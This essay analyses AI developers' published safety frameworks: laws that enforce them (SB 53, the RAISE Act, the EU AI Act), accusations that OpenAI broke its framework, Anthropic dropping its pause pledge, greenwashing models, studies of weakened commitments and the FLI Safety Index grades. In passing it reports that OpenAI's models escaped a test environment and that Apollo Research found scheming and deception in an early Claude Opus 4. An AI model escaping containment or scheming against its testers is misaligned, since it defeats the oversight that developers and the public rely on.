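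New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, and its duties begin in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever they have promised. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has to obey the Act.

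| Law | What a company can do wrong | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Usually no fine at first, then fines for violating an order |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish no framework, depart from it, mislead people about it, or fail to report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
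| AI Act (European Union) | Fail to assess and reduce systemic risks | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mistral signed the European Code in 2025, although METR lists no framework for it. Mistral may still have one, because companies submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk. Europe therefore relies more on officials who can read the documents and object to them, while California relies on outsiders to notice when a company departs from its published rules.

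### Did OpenAI break California's law?

The Midas Project has tested how well this works by twice accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation was that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked extra safeguards. OpenAI said its "ambiguous" Preparedness Framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

Gallagher, who set out the Midas Project's case, adds two details that weaken this defence. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI also said it had no robust way of testing for the ability to work alone for long periods, so on the company's own reading, the rule depended on a condition it could not reliably check.

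A court would have to decide how to read an unclear promise. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking a rule that was unclear at the time, which would favour OpenAI. It would be strange to let a company benefit from its own bad drafting, and OpenAI could have clarified the text before the release instead of afterwards. Still, the text may be ambiguous even though two outside critics find it clear, and this is the weaker of the two accusations.

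In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks in the European Code. OpenAI promised to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk and take the precautions for that tier.

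OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its safety reports for these models did not mention the tiers or include sections on the four risks. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

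OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and the Frontier Governance Framework showed how this work fitted the legal requirements. For cyberattacks, that is a reasonable answer on the substance, because OpenAI had tested Astra thoroughly and given it its highest rating, "Critical", and a tier number would tell readers little more.

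The answer is much weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July, so this was the risk the public had most reason to ask about. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, and its promise to assign them might not include publishing them. But SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had done the assessment, publishing it could have ended the argument.

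Neither accusation has legal force by itself, because only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. Gallagher complained in the spring that nobody was making the companies follow their rules. An official finding would be valuable even without a large fine, because every developer would learn from it how to interpret its own framework.

The fines are tiny relative to the size of these companies. If a court treated each missing tier as a violation, OpenAI would owe at most $12 million for the three releases, about 0.002 per cent of the $730 billion at which Gallagher says investors valued it. Gallagher also reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, the company would earn the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes.

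### One policy for the public and another for the law

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises before OpenAI did. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic lists both documents on its Transparency Hub, but California can enforce only the compliance framework as written.

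Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner". It sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a way to make every company explain how it manages risk. Gallagher fears that if the most safety-conscious developer responds to the law by committing to as little as possible, the others will follow.

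When Anthropic announced the document in December 2025, it said the scaling policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice, including where that went beyond or differed from the law. There is a good argument for keeping the two documents separate. If the scaling policy were legally binding, a slip like Anthropic's three-day delay in testing could have violated state law, and few companies would volunteer for strict deadlines if missing one could be illegal.

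The separation also mattered less for the pause commitment than Gallagher's criticism might suggest. Even if Anthropic had submitted the scaling policy as its legal framework, it could still have dropped the pause in February 2026 by publishing the new version with its reasons, as it did on the day of the change. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to obey the old rule only until then.

Critics have a stronger argument about the credit Anthropic gets for its promises. It can attract recruits and customers with a demanding document while being accountable in court only for a less demanding one. This is fair only if people know which promises the state can enforce, and most readers of the scaling policy probably don't. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may partly address this problem, because it covers statements about a company's management of catastrophic risk in general. If Anthropic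 broke its scaling policy and told the public that it had kept it, the attorney general could plausibly bring a case, even though the policy is voluntary.

### Beyond a company's own words

Gallagher wants someone other than the developers to write the standards. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that companies' auditors apply. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would decide what outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

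Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, defends California's lighter approach because he thinks the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators can't know them, but doesn't think this is a reason to let the companies decide. Even the lighter approach may not last, since in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks nationally.

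For now, deception law supports harsher treatment of a developer that makes safety claims, but only where the claims mislead people. It does not support the idea that a broken promise makes a model more dangerous, or that a silent developer is innocent. A court can hold a company responsible for carelessly causing harm whether or not it promised to be careful. In many American states, a victim's lawyers could show the jury the company's own safety policy as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, though the policy would not settle the question. They might also use Anthropic's policy against a company that had no safety policy of its own.

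Framework laws remove much of the advantage of publishing nothing, at least for companies large enough to fall under them. California sets the same maximum penalty for a developer that publishes no framework as for one that breaks its own. But a company that writes precise rules still takes on stricter legal obligations than one that writes vague ones.

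## Does punishing broken promises lead developers to promise less?

If critics and courts can fault only developers that make promises, a sensible developer may decide to promise nothing, or nothing anyone can check. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a reader of Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. If other developers noticed this too, the anger at Anthropic may have led them to weaken their own policies.

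Environmental campaigners faced this problem more than twenty years ago. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave the oil company BP a mock award for publicising its investments in renewable energy without mentioning its oil exploration. Exxon, which had loudly doubted climate change for years, received less attention from them.

### Why a penalty can silence a company

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) contrast BP with Exxon to introduce an economic model. They define greenwash as publishing good environmental news while withholding the bad.

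The model has a company, investors and an activist. The company runs two projects, and each turns out well for the environment with probability *r*, which everyone knows. The manager has probability θ of learning how each project turned out, but outsiders can't tell what the manager has learned. The manager then reports whatever will raise the share price most. The manager can leave results out but can't lie, because outsiders can check anything the company reports.

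If the company reports one success and says nothing about the other project, the activist investigates. The activist may find proof that the manager hid a failure, and if so runs a campaign that costs the company money. The activist never punishes the failure itself, so a company that admits it, or reports nothing at all, faces no campaign.

The penalty therefore matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Suppose four projects in five succeed, a success adds 10 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and hiding a failure costs the company 9 on average. The table shows the company's value after any penalty.

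| What the manager reports | If managers learn half of their results | If managers learn nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 |
| Only the success | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 12.7 | 5.7 |

When there is a penalty and managers learn only half of their results, the company does best by saying nothing. Silence often means that the manager doesn't know, so investors go on expecting good news. When managers nearly always know, investors read silence as bad news, so the company does best by reporting both results. Without a penalty, it would report only the success in either case.

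Lyon and Maxwell call the companies that go quiet "uninformed greens", because outsiders expect them to do well and they often don't know their own results. If the penalty is heavy enough to stop greenwash altogether, a company with a mixed record stays silent when *r* is above 1/(2 − θ). Companies with a lower *r* report more, since they gain a lot from an unexpected success and lose little by admitting a failure. Oil companies also became more open under pressure. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the major companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports.

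A safety-branded AI developer looks like the model's uninformed green company. The public already expects it to be careful, so another good test result adds little to its reputation, while a bad one does a lot of damage. Its tests for dangerous capabilities also often give ambiguous results, so it can easily excuse not publishing them. By the same reasoning, campaigners would gain more by pressing xAI for its results than by pressing Anthropic. But the model covers companies that choose which true facts to publish. A developer making a promise takes a different risk, because it can't yet know whether it will be able to keep it.

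### How heavy is too heavy?

The simpler payoff model of the race to the top assumed that a developer that paid for real safety never failed. Suppose instead that an honest developer pays 10 for safeguards and still breaks its promise 30 per cent of the time, because it misjudged the technology. A safety reputation is worth 20, and outsiders expose half of all failures and half of all pretenders. If *L* is the penalty for exposure, the average payoffs, again with invented numbers, are:

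- Honest promise: 20 − 10 − (0.3 × 0.5 × *L*)
- Pretence: 20 − (0.5 × *L*)
- Silence, with no promise and no safeguards: 0

| Penalty | Honest promise | Pretence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | −2 | −20 | 0 |
| 80, if silence costs 5 | −2 | −20 | −5 |

A penalty of 20 is too light, because a developer still does best by pretending. At 40 it does best by being honest, but at 80 an honest developer does better to say nothing. Honesty is the best choice only when the penalty is between about 29 and 67. If saying nothing brings a loss of 5, perhaps because customers distrust a developer with no policy, the upper limit rises to 100.

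The limit also depends on how hard the promise is to keep. If the honest developer failed only 10 per cent of the time, it would go on promising until the penalty reached 200, even if it lost nothing by staying silent. Heavy punishment is therefore most likely to discourage ambitious promises about technology that nobody has built yet, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause.

### Companies that keep quiet about climate goals

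Researchers use the term greenhushing for companies playing down their good environmental work. The most quoted estimate, that about a quarter of more than 1,400 large companies do this, comes from South Pole, a consultancy that sells carbon credits. The NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, objects that nobody independently checked the companies' answers. It found no sign of greenhushing in its own analyses of more than 70 companies. Companies such as Nestlé and Nike were instead backing away from carbon neutrality claims that they couldn't support. Danone stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and promised to cut methane from its fresh milk by 30 per cent by 2030. If fear of exposure caused this change, it led Danone to replace a poor claim with a better one.

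The academic evidence is stronger but still mixed. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) covers 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It scores each on 21 questions about its internal efforts, such as whether it had committed to reducing pollution, and 24 about its public reporting and endorsements. Companies that did more also said more, up to a point, but those doing the most said less.

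In the simpler quadratic analyses, that point came at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the average score of 0.41. It fell to 0.45 when the researchers controlled for each company's fixed characteristics and its previous year's reporting. Some of their other comparisons showed no decline. Reputation had a small effect. Companies with no public controversies scored about 0.026 lower on public reporting than those with the worst records, and the difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies.

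Hulbert (2026) reports in *Sounds of silence* that another academic study found up to a quarter of firms greenhush, but links the silence to avoiding attention from the Trump administration. Bloomberg's *Greenhushing Can Keep Costs Higher, Climate Impact X CEO Says* (2025) mentions both greenwashing accusations and political attacks on climate goals. Only the fear of greenwashing accusations supports the objection to punishing hypocrites. Lyon, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, says that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely", and for many American companies that may now be politicians who dislike climate policy.

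### Have AI developers promised less?

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. The table adds up Zhu's counts for each developer.

| Developer | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
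|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| Anthropic | 117 | 88% | 48 |
| Naver | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| xAI | 66 | 65% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 24 | 46% | 57 |

Much of the weakening consists of vaguer wording. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and later compared progress only with "historical rates". Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models it rates as high risk. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months.

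Zhu used Claude models for much of the first round of classification, and no second person independently checked the results. Zhu also counted changes that made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another as weakenings, but the figure is still 70 per cent without them. The developers added 173 commitments as well, so they did not simply promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose promises critics watch most closely, have the highest shares of weakening. This is consistent with criticism driving developers to retreat, but the two companies also started with some of the most demanding promises and compete fiercely with each other. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the weakening to competition. The exceptions for rivals that both companies added support this explanation, because a company mainly worried about critics would be unlikely to announce that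 it might lower its safeguards if a competitor did.

The two causes are harder to separate at xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version left the thresholds out. xAI may have removed them to avoid having to act on them or to avoid the embarrassment of ignoring them.

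The most direct evidence that criticism matters comes from Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky complained that people treated the company's policy as hard commitments, and Mowshowitz took him to be using the angry reaction as another reason to drop those commitments. Companies also seem to expect trouble when they weaken a promise. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. However, Zhu infers no motive, and the gap nearly vanishes if a vague mention of the subject counts as an announcement.

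The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 per cent to 72, after California's law took effect in January 2026. If legal penalties were driving the retreat, it should have sped up. There are too few revisions to rule out a modest effect, however, and Anthropic gave California a thinner document than its scaling policy, which suggests legal caution.

Public anger did not stop new promises either. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises about embedded evaluators seven months after the backlash over the pause commitment. These promises came within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026), so criticism may even have helped produce them.

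### Keeping promises worth making

Mowshowitz replied to Karnofsky that anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. Courts don't enforce voluntary promises, so if nobody minds when a company breaks one, recruits and legislators have no reason to rely on the next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model of the race, in which a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. Leniency might produce more promises, but many would come from pretenders, as they do in the illustration when the penalty is 20.

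The objection is therefore better as an argument about how to punish than as an argument for letting developers off.

**Governments should discourage silence.** Lyon and Maxwell favour policies that encourage companies to measure their own environmental impact, because a company that obviously knows its results can't blame its silence on ignorance. For AI, governments could require every large developer to run the same dangerous-capability tests. Customers would then have good reason to assume the worst about a developer that published nothing. Legislators should also avoid imposing duties only on companies that make promises. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers if these were material or if the company had set a target for them. A company could escape the second condition by setting no target. California's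 SB 53 avoids this mistake by requiring a framework from every developer above a certain size.

Critics can also penalize failures less when a developer announces them itself. In the illustration with a penalty of 80, suppose the penalty for an admitted failure is only 25. An honest developer that always admits its failures then earns 10 − (0.3 × 25) = 2.5, which is better than silence. A pretender loses 5 if it confesses and 20 on average if it hides its failures. But the discount can be too large. If the penalty for an admitted failure were only 10, a pretender that confessed would earn 10, while the honest developer would earn 7. With these numbers, the penalty for an admitted failure has to be between about 14 and 33.

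A discount like this requires outsiders to know what a developer has announced. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Penalties work better if people also give precise promises more credit than vague ones, because a developer that fears exposure can make a vague promise that is hard to prove broken instead of staying silent. Suppose a vague promise earns the full reputational benefit of 20, but outsiders can expose a pretender only 10 per cent of the time. Even with a penalty of 80, vague pretence then has a payoff of 12, more than any other choice. If people gave a vague promise only 5 in credit, the payoff would be −3. The precise, honest promise has a payoff of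 −2, so it would be the best choice as long as silence had a payoff of −5.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* already applies this kind of discount by scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, partly because Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", although other assessments rank Google DeepMind higher. But as the researchers acknowledge, a ranking based on documents also gives companies a reason to write strict promises to improve their reputations. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Rewarding precise wording is safe only if somebody later checks whether the company kept its promises.

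## How should a broken high standard be compared with no standard?

Counting broken promises can't show how a company that broke some compares with one that made none. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index applies the same standard to both.

For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. Each overall score averages the six area grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4. The report also faulted four companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause. The table also shows the grades for two of the six areas.

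| Developer | Overall grade | Safety framework | Current harms | Faulted for weakening a pause pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | no |
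| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | no |

The letter grades make some gaps look larger than they are, because the Institute seems to round down. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 short of passing.

### What the grades reward

Anthropic would still come first in the Index if the indicators on openness were removed. This matters because the Index gives some credit for signing pledges, so a sceptic could suspect that Anthropic came first by saying a lot publicly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern openness, but together they make up only a sixth of the overall grade. Without them, Anthropic's score would fall to about 2.5, and the top four companies would keep their order.

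Openness also raises a company's scores in the other areas, because reviewers can give credit only for tests they know about. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It will therefore underrate companies that do careful work in private and overrate those that exaggerate.

The grades for current harms are a useful check because they cover outcomes, such as safety test scores, privacy and serious incidents. Anthropic came first on these too, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers with no safety framework, did better than Meta, which has one. Publishing a framework evidently doesn't guarantee a good record on the harms people already suffer. These grades are much weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic.

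The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of them share serious concerns about advanced AI. They probably think better of a company that talks openly about catastrophe, and they criticised Mistral for playing it down. A panel that found catastrophe far-fetched might have given the two companies closer grades, although Mistral also got an F for current harms.

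Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers like itself, whose customers can download the models and add their own controls. This is a fair complaint about indicators that look for safeguards in a company's own service, but it doesn't justify skipping tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests matter more when the developer can't take the model back.

The Institute suggests that Chinese companies like DeepSeek may promise less partly because they deal with their government in other ways. Chinese rules require companies to assess the security of their models before release, with fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover. However, the Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed the most extreme risks, so DeepSeek had no published standard for those risks.

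### The same companies in the opposite order

The four companies that the Institute faulted for weakening their pause pledges are the four with the highest grades. The other five had little to weaken, since four of them had no safety framework and xAI's framework set no conditions for halting development.

Zhu's count of changes to safety frameworks gives a similar result. Of the five developers that appear in both studies, the Index ranks Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. Ranking the five by the share of changes that weakened a commitment would put those two last and Meta first.

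Both rankings can be correct, because Zhu measured which direction companies moved and the Index measures where they stand. A company can weaken a demanding standard a lot and still have a better one than a company that never had any. More than three months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the reviewers still thought its framework was the best of the nine. Anthropic's overall grade was still C+, as in December 2025, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C.

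One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, part of the damage is in what other companies now feel free to do, which Anthropic's own grade can't measure.

The panel used both measures. It told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from pausing, and told DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a framework. It also concluded that people should hold companies "to their own words", and that a promise to pause should bind a company whatever its competitors do.

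### Ten safeguards and three companies

People who compare developers tend to follow one of four rules:

- Treat companies that profess safety more harshly.
- Judge every company's conduct by one standard.
- Give companies credit for having promised.
- Look more closely at companies that promise, but impose the same sanctions on everyone.

Suppose experts agree on ten equally important safeguards. An ambitious company promised all ten and uses seven. A modest company promised three and uses all three. A silent company promised nothing and uses one.

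Anthropic most resembles the ambitious company. Lovely (2025) found in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company was keeping most of its promises but had dropped the one to define ASL-4. It also seemed to have missed a November 2024 deadline for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to appoint three of its five directors, as its website listed only four directors in total in May 2025.

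Anthropic resembles the modest company as well, because its legal compliance framework asks so little. DeepSeek is the closest to the silent company.

The table gives each company one point for every missing safeguard, then adjusts the total as each rule requires. A higher total means harsher treatment. The adjustments are invented.

| Rule | Ambitious (promised 10, uses 7) | Modest (promised 3, uses 3) | Silent (promised 0, uses 1) |
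|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher on professed safety: 3 extra points per broken promise | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| One standard for conduct | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Credit for promising: 0.2 points off per promise | 1 | 6.4 | 9 |
| Closer scrutiny, equal sanctions: points multiplied by the chance of discovery (90%, 50% and 30%) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

### Harsher treatment for companies that profess safety

Elmore would oppose Anthropic especially strongly even if it kept every promise. Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz want an extra penalty only when a company breaks a promise.

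When two companies behave equally badly, it is reasonable to put some extra blame on the one that broke its word, but the rule fails when that company is also the safer one. If each broken promise adds *k* points, the ambitious company has 3 + 3*k* points and the silent company has 9. The ambitious company scores worse only if *k* is more than 2, so a critic who condemns it more must think that breaking a promise to install a safeguard is more than twice as bad as not having the safeguard. That might be true if the safeguard is trivial and the promise was a deliberate lie. It is hard to believe about filters that stop a model from helping to make a pathogen, since the people who might die would not care much which company had promised what.

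The ambitious company could also cut its score from 12 to 3 by promising only the seven safeguards it already uses, without protecting anyone better.

Holding companies to their own promises also has this problem when the promise is to pause, because a promise binds only the companies that make it. If the four highest-graded companies all honoured a unilateral pledge to pause, the other five could carry on. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", which is a reason to extend them to every company.

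Anthropic also may not get the harshest treatment in practice. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had largely avoided public rebukes from departing researchers, most of which were aimed at OpenAI. Brangus, in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, adds that many people in AI safety soften their public criticism of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, because they may need access to its models.

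### One standard for everyone's conduct

The Index mostly follows this rule, and it ranks the three companies sensibly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic similarly asks people to judge a policy change on its merits, without presuming it is bad or harmless. He worries that people will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes.

Critics who agree on this rule still disagree about whether to compare a company with its rivals or with what would be safe. Brangus thinks OpenAI and xAI are more irresponsible than Anthropic, but imagines four companies building portals to bring superior beings into our world. If reckless people ran three of them, Brangus argues, nobody would call the fourth reasonable because it occasionally lobbied for portal regulation. People would ask why any of it was legal. Mowshowitz makes the same point on thezvi, writing that "reality does not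 grade on a curve".

In an online argument in 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said it was a mistake to evaluate a developer "in a vacuum", because if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, someone less careful would. Stein-Perlman would want Anthropic to slow down if there were no other developers. One critic replied that small differences between companies hardly matter when all of them are heading for the same disaster, and asked whether being better than OpenAI was "really the standard we're aiming for".

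The right comparison depends partly on the question being asked. An engineer choosing between job offers needs to know which company is better. awestover's *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* advises people who insist on making AI more capable to do it at Anthropic, or failing that at Google DeepMind. A legislator needs to know whether any of the companies is safe enough. If the minimum acceptable number of safeguards were nine, the ambitious company would fall short and should not be allowed to release its model, even though it would be the best of the three.

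Judging companies only by their conduct means treating one that promised more than seven safeguards but uses only seven the same as one that promised nothing and uses seven. That is implausible when people relied on the promise, such as engineers who turned down other jobs.

Graders can also find it hard to ignore a company's reputation, and a standard is only common if they ask every company the same questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI has offered its models to the military "without ideological constraints". But the Institute notes that its reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They cited a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although Dario Amodei has said he doesn't know whether Claude played any part. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, so the effect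 was probably small.

### Credit for having promised

Some people are lenient towards Anthropic because they fear that attacking careful developers helps careless ones. Others think a company deserves some credit for admitting a danger and promising to deal with it, even when it falls short.

Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. A commenter on Lovely's article thought it strange that Anthropic did not then hire Apollo to test the final version, but "far worse" that other companies neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions.

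Giving credit for promises ranks the companies in the table sensibly, but it misranks a fourth company that promises all ten safeguards and uses none. With 0.2 points off for each promise, that company scores 8, which is better than the silent company's 9, even though the silent company uses one safeguard. Any credit above 0.1 points per promise puts the fourth company ahead of the silent one.

The Institute's panel came close to doing this. Companies without a safety framework got slightly better marks for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Their marks were still very low, so the credit did little to hide the lack of a framework.

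Giving credit only for promises that a company keeps would count safeguards twice, because using a safeguard already improves the company's score for conduct. Giving outsiders information they can use seems to deserve separate credit. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing the early version, which helped people judge the final one. It would have deserved credit for that even if it had never promised to publish anything.

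### Closer scrutiny, equal sanctions

Stein-Perlman's own criticism of Anthropic is close to this rule. *Asks for Anthropic* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) made nineteen requests of Anthropic, such as giving outside auditors good access and letting them publish their findings, publishing the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and releasing former staff from agreements not to criticise the company. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was the best of the leading developers on safety, and chose it because it was "most likely to listen to me". A list for any other company would have included most of the same requests and many more.

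This is a good reason to spend more time on Anthropic, but it has no bearing on how much blame the company deserves. Stein-Perlman also criticized other developers, having called Google DeepMind's framework "weak and unambitious" a few months earlier. In 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI Lab Watch* that every leading American developer opposed strong regulation to some degree.

Two and a half days after publishing the requests, Stein-Perlman added a note saying that the list was fine but that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". By then the discussion had moved on to whether Anthropic had any real plan for making powerful AI safe. One participant compared the company to people piling up uranium upwind of a city and promising to write safety cases.

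Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that many of the requests were impossible, partly because no auditors or audit standards for AI safety existed yet. He also said that a loud minority made the people around AI safety the most hostile community he spent time in, and that he understood why colleagues avoided it. The burden of scrutiny therefore falls mainly on companies whose staff are willing to answer. Others in the discussion blamed Anthropic's strict confidentiality rules for much of the difficulty, and one argued that a company imposing such risks on the public owes the public direct answers.

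Anthropic has since done some of what Stein-Perlman wanted. It set up a bug bounty and let METR's evaluators work in its offices. Nothing shows that the list caused either change, but they are some evidence that Anthropic was a sensible company to ask.

The Midas Project focuses on Anthropic for a different reason. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important because the law let the company leave its demanding promises in a voluntary document, "not because it's the worst". Gallagher's proposed independent standards would still apply equally to Anthropic and xAI.

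In the table, however, closer scrutiny and equal sanctions produce an unfair result. Critics read everything the ambitious company publishes and find 90 per cent of its missing safeguards, but they find only 30 per cent of the silent company's. That is an average of 2.7 safeguards in each case. The modest company receives the largest penalty, and the other two receive the same one, although the silent company is missing three times as many safeguards as the ambitious one.

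Companies can keep their missing safeguards hard to discover by staying silent. Only five of the nine companies answered the Institute's latest survey. xAI, which had answered the previous ones, did not, and this counted against it on just one of 37 indicators. If critics found the silent company's missing safeguards as often as the ambitious company's, the silent company's average penalty would rise from 2.7 to 8.1. To find them that often, critics would have to spend most of their time on companies that publish little and rarely reply, and Stein-Perlman and the Midas Project have good reasons to do the opposite.
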